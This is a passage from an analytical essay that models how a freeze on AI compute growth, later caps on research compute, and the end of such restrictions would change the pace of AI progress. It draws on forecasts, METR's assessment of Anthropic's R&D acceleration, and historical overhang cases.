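Forecasts for 2027 could easily prove too early. Lifland and colleagues published theirs quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions. Their methods also give different dates for SAR. The AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Extrapolating the trend in how much Anthropic's employees say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and employees may overstate the speedup.

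In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under half. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028.

ronbodkin's own model shows how much can hang on a single assumption. It starts from the AI Futures Project's approach but separates two research skills. One is predicting which small experiments will still work at full scale, which AI can practise because the results come back quickly. The other is judging whether a better test score means that a model is really more useful, which is much harder to measure. If AI improves at both skills as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If it improves at the second skill only a sixth as fast, TED-AI arrives in February 2029.

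A freeze from January 2027 would delay a milestone due in mid-2027 by between six weeks and eight months, but it would delay one due 20 months later, in February 2029, by between 2.4 and 5.4 years. The slower model is plausible, and if it is right, a freeze would regain much of the value it loses under the new forecasts.

A freeze in January 2027 would therefore delay AI most if milestones were due later than the people now calling for urgency expect. Suppose a milestone is equally likely to be due in July 2027 or January 2030. Counting only the largest run, the average delay is about five years, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the later date. A government that imposed the freeze would gain either a few months or most of a decade, and it couldn't know which when it acted.

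A freeze planned for 2029 delays AI less than one in 2027 in both cases. If AC arrives in 2027, the 2029 freeze comes too late to delay it. If AC would otherwise arrive in early 2030, as in the original runs, the freeze delays it by about a year. Most of the delay comes after AC, because the freeze stretches the time from AC to ASI to four years.

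## What changes once AI systems do the research?

If compute growth froze today, developers could add research labour only by hiring people or buying more help from AI. Once AI systems do the research, better software adds labour too. A better-trained model does each task better, and a more efficient one needs less computing power per task, so a developer can run more copies on the same chips. Those copies then look for further software improvements, so research effort can keep growing while the number of chips stays fixed.

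Once AI systems do the research, a freeze also limits the supply of research labour. Unlike human researchers, AI researchers run on chips that are also needed for experiments, training runs and paying users. Under a freeze, a developer can get more AI labour only by taking chips from other work or by improving its software.

### When progress speeds up on fixed compute

Under Jones's law, each doubling of software efficiency makes further improvements harder to find. If AI does the research, the same doubling also increases research effort. Progress then speeds up even with fixed compute if the added effort outweighs the added difficulty.

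Let f be the ratio of the two, measured in doublings. If f is 0.5, the extra effort makes up for half of the extra difficulty. Starting from steady growth, with human staff and compute both held constant, the speed of algorithmic progress after t years is:

g = g0/(1 + (1 − f) × r × t)

Here r is the growth rate of research effort before the freeze. If f is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier one, in which research effort stays flat during the freeze. The table uses r = 0.476, as in the earlier example.

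| Strength of the feedback, f | Speed after 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 51% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 72% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 111% | 124% | 191% |
| 1.5 | 131% | 191% | No limit after 4.2 years |

The formula breaks down at the last entry, since nothing real grows infinitely fast. The table also shows that crossing the threshold isn't enough for an explosion, since progress takes more than five years to double its speed when f is 1.2. These changes happen sooner if AI has already sped up research when the freeze begins. If software is improving twice as fast as in the example, each change takes half as long, including the slowdown when f is below one.

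Cunningham and colleagues derive the same threshold and try to measure how close AI is to it using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reported gains among AI engineers suggest that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes f about 0.6. A doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so it would have to nearly double research productivity to meet the threshold. At present it raises productivity by about 50%.

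They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and see evidence that the 9% has been rising. But the figure is based on how much more productive engineers feel, and research effort would rise by less than that if the number of experiments were fixed.

Even fully automated research can slow down if ideas get harder to find quickly enough, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They disagree with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Progress can also speed up for a while and then stop accelerating. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute needed for that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient.

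### Forethought's case for acceleration

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that f would exceed one. It considers what would happen if AI systems could do every research task at an AI company and the hardware stayed the same from then on.

The argument depends on whether AI software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. By one estimate, the compute needed to train a language model of a given ability halves every eight months. The price of running one has halved about every 3.6 months, though cheaper chips and thinner profit margins explain part of that. Forethought estimates that training and running efficiency both double about every six months, and concludes that software has probably improved faster than the research workforce has grown. If so, each doubling of researchers has produced more than one doubling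 of software efficiency, and AI systems doing the research would speed up their own progress if their number doubled with each doubling of efficiency.

Attributing past AI progress to researchers alone probably gives them too much credit, because their compute for experiments was growing as well. In a freeze, AI systems doing the research would have to make progress without that growth.

In the earlier example, which allows for this, a 1% increase in labour raises research effort by only 0.24%, and β is about 0.43 on the same scale. Each doubling of software efficiency would therefore have to add about 1.8 doublings of labour to keep progress at the same speed. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula that gives labour more weight, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. With the example's growth rates,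 that formula lowers the requirement to about 1.2 doublings.

If running efficiency doubles along with training efficiency, developers get one of those doublings by running twice as many copies. The rest has to come from better researchers, so each doubling of software would have to make each copy between 12% and 75% more useful, depending on which weights are right. An improvement of 12% seems achievable and 75% seems demanding, so I would not treat either acceleration or a gradual slowdown as the default.

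### The compute-bottleneck objection

In both formulas, the elasticity of labour stays the same however abundant labour becomes. Critics of the acceleration argument doubt that this is realistic, because researchers have to run experiments to find out what works. Beyond some point, they argue, a developer with a fixed number of chips would gain almost nothing from more AI researchers, however clever they were.

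Economists express the disagreement with a production function called CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution". Applied to AI research, it gives the pace of software progress, Y, from experiment compute, K, and labour, L:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets the relative importance of the two inputs, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits the result, so Y has a ceiling if K is fixed. When ρ is zero, the function becomes the kind Tadepalli uses, which has no ceiling. When ρ is positive, labour replaces compute easily. The table shows how many times faster software would improve with more labour and the same compute, if α is 0.5.

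| Substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Weak (ρ = −0.4) | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 6 |
| Moderate (ρ = −0.2) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| Neutral (ρ = 0) | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| Strong (ρ = 0.5) | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

Epoch AI has argued for the objection using a study of American manufacturing, which implies a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, software progress on today's chips could never be more than about six times as fast as it is now. Even that speed wouldn't last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort stayed at its maximum.

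Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Studies of manufacturing typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey the paper cites, eight AI researchers guessed that AI would progress six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

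According to the note, developers could also run more experiments on a fixed number of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. This helps only if small experiments remain informative, because the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs wouldn't change.

Forethought considers a maximum speed-up below 10× implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible, so it puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. It bases this judgement on conversations with researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. The criticism of the factory data is convincing, but it leaves ρ for AI research unknown and doesn't show that it is close to zero.

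Forethought estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which it defines as a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year on the same hardware. A much smaller rise could cancel most of a freeze's effect. Effective compute grew about fifteenfold a year before the freeze. To keep up that growth with training compute frozen, software would have to improve about 2.5 times as fast as before. Ten times the labour gives roughly that speed in every row of the table except the first.

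The value of ρ matters more for how long developers could keep this up. If ideas get harder to find at the rate in the earlier example, research effort would have to grow more than fivefold a year to maintain the pace of progress. With weak substitution, developers would reach the ceiling within about six months, even with unlimited labour. With moderate substitution, they would have at most a year and a half before the freeze slowed them down again.

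### A freeze just before the Automated Coder

In the AI Futures Model, unlimited coding labour can raise research effort at most about 15-fold. AI that chose better experiments could raise it further.

Suppose a freeze begins just before AC, and AI coders then immediately raise research effort 15-fold and keep it there. With the earlier example's inputs, algorithmic progress would jump to 15 times its old speed. But developers would also add to the stock of past research 15 times as fast, so progress would slow by half in about seven weeks. It would return to its old speed after two years and fall to 41% of that speed after five.

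In the first two years, developers would make as much algorithmic progress as they used to make in 5.7 years. That would raise effective compute about 500-fold, which ordinarily takes a little over two years of growth in software and training compute together. This estimate is generous because some of the 15-fold gain would already have happened before AC, and the rest would arrive gradually.

A freeze this late would therefore do little to stop AI from taking over coding, because the chips for that would already be running. It would have more effect once coding is no longer the constraint, because developers couldn't run more experiments and would have to get more from each one to speed up progress. This fits the simulated 2029 freeze, which delays ASI much more than AC. How long the effect lasts depends on how quickly AI learns to judge which experiments are worth running.

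### How much AI speeds up research now

The best public evidence on an AI company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central finding is that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate is based on a company benchmark score, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that including models from other laboratories lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. The finding also mainly covers well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade.

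*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found nothing, including a shortage of compute, that would obviously prevent further acceleration. This is weak evidence about a freeze, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. METR also understood that AI couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might.

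Anthropic's own public estimate was lower. In a report released in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic considered a factor of two plausible in the private version of the report, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

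#### From faster models to faster researchers

If AI doubles the overall speed of progress, it must speed up researchers by much more. Cotra estimates how much by working backwards from METR's result. Because training compute supplies part of the progress, algorithmic progress would have to run about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra arrives at about ten times after allowing for ideas having become harder to find since the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of 12 times.

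Cotra uses "ten times" to mean that researchers get as much done as if they experienced ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less. With the labour elasticity of 0.24 used earlier, even a threefold rise in research effort would take a hundred times as many people. AI may be doing something that extra staff can't, or growth in compute may explain some of the acceleration.

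Other measurements from 2026 give smaller gains:

- In a spring survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and three times in its speed. METR's own staff gave some of the lowest answers.
- Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code as in 2024. A July note from METR (2026) converts this into a gain in overall research productivity, which comes to about 2.8 times if researchers used to spend half their time coding. That is the opinion of one METR researcher, Thomas Kwa, and some colleagues disagree.
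- Anthropic's staff put their gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, at about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that the model helped as much as running every employee at four times the speed would.

The figures cover different people and months, so they don't rule out a tenfold gain by October. Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they are getting harder to run. In February, METR (2026) judged its latest trial unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured gain too small. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models are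 also getting harder to measure.

#### Did compute help?

Tadepalli argues that growing R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, and that accounting for it lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but researchers also use compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to buy more R&D compute.

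Under Tadepalli's formula, the 2.8-fold gain in labour from Kwa's note would make software progress about 1.8 times as fast if R&D compute stayed on its old path. If R&D compute also rose to 2.8 times its old path, software would improve 2.8 times as fast. With software supplying half of all progress, overall progress would be 1.9 times as fast, which happens to match METR's central estimate. A freeze would prevent the part of this speedup that comes from extra compute.

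This shows only that the explanation is possible. Tadepalli infers the growth in compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the data that could confirm it are not public.

One small study suggests how much compute automated research can use. METR let AI agents try the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. The best agents, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, beat human researchers only on budgets of up to about $3,000. METR thinks its setup wasted compute, and developers have released stronger models since, so the $3,000 threshold is probably out of date. The high share spent on experiments may last longer if AI labour keeps getting cheaper.

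### What would show that a late freeze still bites

Data on how developers divide their research budgets would be particularly useful for predicting the effect of a late freeze. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, cheap AI labour makes experiments more valuable, and developers will spend a growing share of their budgets on them. Under the CES function with weak substitution, a hundredfold increase in labour on fixed compute would raise the elasticity of progress to experiment compute from 0.5 to 0.86, so a late freeze would still have a large effect. With strong substitution, the elasticity would fall to 0.09 and a late freeze would have very little effect. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute any company uses to run AI researchers, so nobody outside the companies can calculate these budget shares yet.

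A developer could also run Cunningham and colleagues' trial with AI systems instead of human researchers, which they suggest would be cheaper. The trial gives teams different amounts of compute. If the teams with little compute soon fell behind, a freeze would still slow progress. If they kept up by designing smaller experiments, and their discoveries also worked in the largest training runs, a freeze probably wouldn't slow it.

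The clearest evidence that a late freeze would do little to slow AI progress would be a company whose progress kept accelerating for a year while its R&D compute stayed flat. A few months of acceleration wouldn't be enough, because progress can speed up briefly even if research labor is a weak substitute for compute. Another doubling of Anthropic's speed wouldn't settle the question if its compute were still growing.

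## Does progress catch up after a freeze ends?

A freeze could end because Congress repeals it, a court strikes it down, or its term runs out. Opponents of restrictions on AI often warn that the lost progress would then come back all at once. During a freeze, engineers may keep improving chips and algorithms that developers can't fully use. Once it ends, developers could use all the improvements together, and capability would jump. This unused room for fast progress is called overhang.

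*Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis by the research group AI Impacts, compares two simple models. In one, the level of progress developers could reach keeps rising along its old curve during the restriction, and they return to that curve afterwards. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from wherever it stopped, so a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two, but doesn't know where.

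How quickly progress catches up depends largely on whether developers can make good use of a sudden increase in compute. AI Impacts asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been nearly as good, compute matters most and developers could catch up quickly. A much weaker model would mean that they also need algorithms and experience that take years to build up. A team would probably do better with a training run of 10^28 operations if it had completed a run of 10^27 operations the year before.

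AI progress also drives further progress, because better models bring in revenue, investors, staff and data. A pause weakens these feedback loops, which makes a full return to the old curve less likely. A compute growth freeze would weaken them less than a halt to research would, since developers could still release better models and charge for them. They could also use most new algorithms as soon as they found them, so any large overhang would have to come from chips.

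### A two-year freeze

Both outcomes are possible in the knowledge-stock model. Suppose research effort has been growing at the earlier example's rate (r = 0.476), and then all of it, labour included, stays flat for two years. The knowledge stock grows from 2.1 to 4.1 years of work at the frozen level. Software makes as much progress as it would have made in 1.4 years at the old speed, so when the freeze ends it is only about 0.6 years behind where it would have been.

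If research effort then grows at its old rate from the frozen level, the delay u years after the freeze is:

delay = 2 − ln(1 + 2r × e^(−ru))/r

If research effort instead jumps straight back to its old trend, the delay is:

delay = −ln(1 − (e^(2r) − 1 − 2r) × e^(−r(u + 2)))/r

The research that developers missed during the freeze, as a fraction of the stock they started with, is e^(2r) − 1 − 2r, or 0.64. The table also includes a middle case, in which research effort immediately regains one of its two missing years of growth and never regains the other.

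| Years after the freeze ends | Growth resumes from the frozen level | Half the missing growth returns at once | Effort jumps back to its old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 years behind | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1.82 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

If compute growth resumes from the frozen level, the delay rises towards the full two years, and 70% of it arrives after the freeze ends. Anyone judging the freeze on the day it ended would therefore miss most of its eventual effect. Developers do more research each year, but only as much as they would have done two years earlier without the freeze. Software progress restarts at 51% of its old speed and takes three years to get back to 81%.

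If research effort jumps back to its old trend, the delay shrinks to less than seven weeks within three years. The missed research is a fixed amount, so it matters less as the total stock of research grows. In the long run, software is as far behind as research effort is.

These figures change somewhat if a freeze stops only compute growth while labour keeps growing. Software is then about five months behind at the end of two years. If compute growth resumes from the frozen level, the delay eventually reaches 1.4 years.

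Even in the case with the most catching up, software catches up gradually, improving a third faster than before the freeze at first and only 6% faster after three years. Any sudden jump would come from training compute. At fivefold growth a year, two missing years amount to a factor of 25, which a developer with enough chips could make up in one training run. With software efficiency tripling every year, that jump is worth 1.2 years of ordinary growth in effective compute.

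### Restrictions that let compute pile up

A ban on research or on large training runs creates more overhang than a freeze, because developers can keep adding chips during the ban. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates the effect for a laboratory that pauses its capability research when it reaches the Automated Coder. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months throughout, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. Without the pause, the laboratory would need 18 months to reach AI that beats top experts at virtually everything.

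After a 12-month pause, the laboratory resumes with four times as much compute and twice the research speed as before. By Gan's formula, it reaches the final milestone only about five months late. If its compute had not grown during the pause, it would have been 12 months late.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a similar objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Plan A would pause software progress from about 2030 but let compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast as without the deal if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the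 danger, and Plan A relies on each country being able to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats.

The growing stock of chips would also make such a deal harder to keep. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a country that is six months behind the leader and secretly breaks a joint pause. It would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it broke the pause at the start, but only 5.74 months if it did so two years later, with compute still doubling every six months. Its rival would then have much less time to notice and respond. The inputs are illustrative, but the catch-up time shrinks because compute keeps growing, and a freeze on both countries' compute would prevent that.

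Forethought leans towards starting with the opposite of Plan A, by banning the construction of data centres and chip factories while letting software advance slowly. Governments could add chips later if that seemed safer, but would find it very hard to destroy chips they already had. Two disadvantages are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that better software may make models harder to understand, for example if they stop reasoning in readable text.

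### What could companies stockpile?

How much compute could return at once depends on which part of the supply chain a freeze blocks.

| What the law bans | What companies could store up | What they would still lack when it ended | Likely path afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building data centres | Chips, money, some power supply | Finished buildings | Slow start, then partial catch-up |
| Installing chips | Chips, buildings, power, money | Very little | Closest to a jump back to trend |
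| Making AI chips | Money, chip designs, buildings, power | Chips | Closest to resuming from the frozen level |

Some companies already have chips they can't use. *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) attributes the idle servers to a shortage of electricity at data centres. Amazon is reportedly still receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment every month, although some of its sites aren't ready (TechSpot, *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout*, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has described the same problem, saying that he lacks "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power (TechRadar, *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*).

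Companies can store chips, but these stockpiles are tiny compared with what a catch-up would need. Amazon's $5 billion stockpile is worth less than two days of the industry's spending on chips and data centres. If the trend is for compute to grow 2.6-fold a year, the world would need 6.8 times its present capacity to return to trend after a two-year freeze. Companies would therefore have to store nearly six times as much computing power as they now have running. The stored chips would earn nothing, and would lose value as newer chips came out.

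A company that knew when the ban would end could wait to buy chips until shortly before then. If chipmakers kept raising output 2.5-fold a year, they would make about 44% of the chips produced during the two-year ban in its last six months. If companies bought only those chips, the world's compute would come within about eight months of its old trend. But chipmakers would be unlikely to keep expanding for customers who weren't allowed to install new chips. If nobody knew the end date, buyers would have even less reason to stock up.

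#### After a construction ban

When a construction ban ended, companies would have chips but nowhere to put them. New data centres would take the usual one to two years to build, and a 6.8-fold increase in compute would add about ten months under the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Shortages of equipment and labour, along with slow permits, already delay projects, according to Bryant's *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (2026). The shortages would get worse after a ban because every developer would start building at the same time.

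Electricity might be easier to get, because a ban on data centres alone would let utilities keep adding power plants. Half-finished sites could also open sooner than new ones. I therefore expect that compute would stay well below its old trend for at least a year after a construction ban, then regain part of the loss.

#### After a halt in chip production

A halt in chip production would leave the fewest resources for catching up afterward. Epoch AI notes that companies usually buy AI chips weeks or months after factories make the main parts, so the unsold supply made before the halt would soon run out. When the halt ended, factories could at best resume their old output. Engineers could have designed more powerful chips in the meantime, but they would have had no chance to learn from making them, and some suppliers and skilled workers would have moved to other work.

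Money is the easiest thing to store under any of these bans. A freeze would make developers' existing chips more valuable, and developers could save the profits to spend later. Investors might be less patient, especially if they expected the government to intervene again.

### How bans on other technologies ended

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by a rapid return to the old trend. It found only one case that came close. The land speed record hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Then drivers put jet engines in cars, and the record rose very fast for two years, though not quite to its old trend. A LessWrong discussion of the search, under the same title, adds the US Navy between the world wars as a possible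 partial case.

This is only modest evidence against overhang in AI. Few technologies have gone through a ban that governments later lifted completely, so most of the graphs don't test the idea. The land speed record does suggest when overhang is likely. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so engine makers carried on as normal. AI companies, by contrast, are the main customers for AI chips, so a worldwide freeze would take away much of the reason to improve them. A freeze in one country would affect chipmakers less if they could sell elsewhere.

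The search also led AI Impacts to doubt that temporary bans end without leaving restrictions behind. The people who win a ban are usually still around to defend it when it is due to expire, and lawmakers often replace it with permanent rules. In 1974, for example, the U.S. National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines followed a year later, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt.

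American data centre bans are starting to follow this pattern. In July, New York announced a halt of up to a year on new large data centres, meant to give the state time to write rules (Associated Press, 2026, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centres*). A bill with strict regulations is now on its way to the governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). In Edmond, Oklahoma, the city council voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium to June 2027 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). The Senate's moratorium would end only when Congress had set conditions for new data centres, and those conditions would slow any catch-up.

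AI Impacts lists ways a ban could still end suddenly. A court might find it illegal, or a government might drop it after a rival country's breakthrough. In the second case, the government would probably also help developers build as fast as they could.

Some critics of compute limits think AI could end up ahead of its old trend. Developers with a fixed number of chips might discover far more efficient methods, then apply them to much more compute once the freeze ended. AI Impacts doubts that developers have neglected such methods. If the critics are right, this risk is greater with a longer freeze.

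### Do short pauses backfire?

Overhang matters most to people who want extra time at a particular stage of AI development. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof calls this stage a "critical window", when AI is advanced enough for researchers to study the coming dangers and get useful help from it, but not yet very dangerous. A pause that ends before the window opens only postpones the window. If progress then speeds up because of overhang, AI passes through the window faster than it would have without the pause.

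The loss is greater if the pause is long or strict, or if it ends just before the window. felipecalerof therefore prefers a slowdown that begins before the window and lasts through it.

The argument is mainly about limits on training runs, but we can use the two-year example to test whether it also applies to a freeze. Suppose software would normally take 12 months to pass through the window.

| When software reaches the window | Time in the window if growth resumes from the frozen level | If effort jumps back to its old trend |
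|---|---|---|
| As the freeze ends | 20 months | 9.5 months |
| After two more years' worth of progress | 14 months | 11 months |

felipecalerof is right about the jump, although the loss from software alone is at most two and a half months. If growth resumes from the frozen level, the freeze adds time to the window even though it ended before the window opened. Both effects fade with distance, as the argument predicts.

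Growth in training compute can shorten the window more than faster software progress does. If training compute leaps 25-fold when the freeze ends, developers gain 1.2 years' worth of progress in one training run and could skip a 12-month window altogether. Even after a six-month freeze, the leap in training compute would shorten the window by three to four months, while faster software progress would shorten it by only about a week. If training compute instead grows fivefold a year from its frozen level, the window after a two-year freeze lasts about 14 months, counting both software and training compute.

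A short early pause is therefore most likely to backfire if developers can keep adding chips or store them in ready-to-use buildings, and least likely to backfire after a halt in chip production. felipecalerof also acknowledges that overhang may grow more slowly the longer a slowdown lasts, because weaker demand for chips would slow their improvement. Chips are already scarce, so fewer would go unused.

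Spending less time in the window could even be an advantage if that stage is dangerous. In Gan's first model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% by almost five percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing during the pause. The laboratory waits while its models are still fairly safe, then spends less time with the more dangerous ones. This assumes that advancing twice as fast is no more than twice as dangerous per month. The benefit could disappear if haste makes developers careless.

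A government could also control how fast compute grows after a freeze ends. AI Impacts suggests a limit that rises gradually instead of one that vanishes on a fixed date. Applied to a freeze, this would mean letting companies switch on their stored chips a few at a time, so that total compute grew no faster than it did before the freeze. Developers would then stay behind their old trend, however many chips they had stored.

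## What can still slow progress at short notice?

A freeze affects only future chips. To slow AI within weeks, a government would have to restrict the chips or models that developers already have. Recent proposals would do this by cutting research compute, by capping the share of compute that goes into making models more capable, or by making companies wait before they use a new model in their own research.

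### A tenfold cut in research compute

In 2026, forecasters modified the AI Futures Model to estimate what would happen if an AI company suddenly and permanently lost 90% of its R&D compute. They estimated that progress would immediately become ten times slower, then partly recover to about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the cut came two years before AC, the median estimate is that progress would end up about five times slower.

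These figures compare the cut with a freeze, not with normal growth. In both cases compute and staff stop growing on the same day, and the only difference is whether the company keeps all its chips or a tenth of them. The sixfold slowdown is therefore in addition to any slowdown the freeze causes.

The model adds up each year's training at that year's software efficiency. Let T be the training compute used per year, A software efficiency and E the effective compute accumulated so far. The speed of progress is then the yearly addition divided by the total:

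speed = T × A / E

Suppose a company has 100 units of effective compute and is adding 50 a year. If it loses 90% of its chips, it still has the 100 units, because it keeps its trained models, but the amount it adds each year immediately falls tenfold, to 5.

The partial recovery comes from software. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, though more slowly, so the remaining chips add more each year. The speed rises as long as software efficiency grows faster than E, and levels off when the two grow at the same rate.

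To find where it settles, we can compare the two companies at the same level of capability. Let N be the number of times slower the company with fewer chips is by then. It is slower for two reasons. It does less research, by a factor k, and the next improvement is harder to find, because it has needed better software to get this far on a tenth of the hardware. The formula for speed gives the size of that software advantage: with a tenth of T, the same E and a speed N times lower, A must be 10/N times higher. Under Jones's law, that makes further improvements (10/N)^β times harder, so:

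N = k × (10/N)^β

Solving for N gives:

N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

If β is very large, software hardly improves for either company, and N is the full ten. If β is near zero, better software doesn't make the next idea harder to find, so N equals k, the factor by which research effort falls. If research effort falls tenfold, N is ten whatever β is.

The inputs used in earlier sections give similar numbers. With β at about 0.43, and a tenfold cut in experiment compute reducing research effort 2.5-fold, N is about 3.8. If AI systems do the research, a compute cut can also reduce the labour available. If labour also fell tenfold, research effort would fall 4.4-fold and N would rise to 5.6. This probably helps explain why the estimate is lower two years before AC, when more of the work is still done by human researchers, whose labour doesn't depend on chips.

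Most of the uncertainty in the sixfold figure comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. If it is improving slowly despite fast-growing research effort, ideas must be hard to find, and a company can't easily make up for lost chips with better algorithms. The next most important input is the elasticity of software progress to experiment compute. The capability level at which the cut happens matters less; with the other inputs at their medians, N stays between about 5.2 and 6.

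The model also treats all of AI development as one continuous training run. Real developers sometimes have to start again with a new architecture, which would take much longer on a tenth of the chips, so a real cut might slow them more than the model predicts. But the model cuts compute for experiments, AI researchers and final training by the same proportion. A company could instead choose to protect whichever mattered most, which might reduce the slowdown.

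The next table shows how much sooner a cut takes effect than a freeze. It uses the earlier example, in which human labour keeps growing, with effective compute starting at 1.

| | After 1 month | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.25 | 15 | About 760,000 |
| Growth freeze | 1.24 | 5.6 | About 140 |
| Tenfold cut, then a freeze | 1.02 | 1.3 | 5.5 |

After a month, the effect of the freeze is barely detectable, while losing 90% of its chips would have stopped nearly all of a developer's progress. After a year, the freeze has set developers back about four months, and the cut almost eleven. A developer would need five years after the cut to make as much progress as it would in one year of the freeze.

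A cut in compute can delay AI for long only if a freeze then keeps compute at the lower level. If developers could rebuild, they would follow roughly their old path a few years late, with the advantage of the research they had already done. The delay would then last no longer than it took to regain the lost compute. At recent growth rates of 2.6 to 4 times a year, making up a tenfold loss would take between 20 months and two and a half years.

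### Capping the share spent on capabilities

A government could cut research compute without switching off any chips by requiring companies to use them for something else. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed several ways to do this. The simplest would make companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would amount to a pause in training. The next would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose results companies must publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The publication requirement is meant to stop companies from passing off capabilities research as safety work, since competitors would benefit from the results too. The group thinks the U.S. government could impose some form of pacing with little setup time.

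Larsen and Dean proposed a milder cap in November. From January 2027, a company could use at most 15% of its compute for experiments, training, data generation and the AI systems that help with them. In their example, an unrestricted company uses 19% of its compute to serve customers and 4% for safety and other non-capabilities research. The cap would reduce that company's capabilities compute by a little more than a factor of four.

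The estimate of a year's delay is close to what the formula for N gives. A fourfold cut makes progress about three times slower, so a milestone six months away would take 18 months. But the match isn't an independent check, because the formula comes from a version of the same model.

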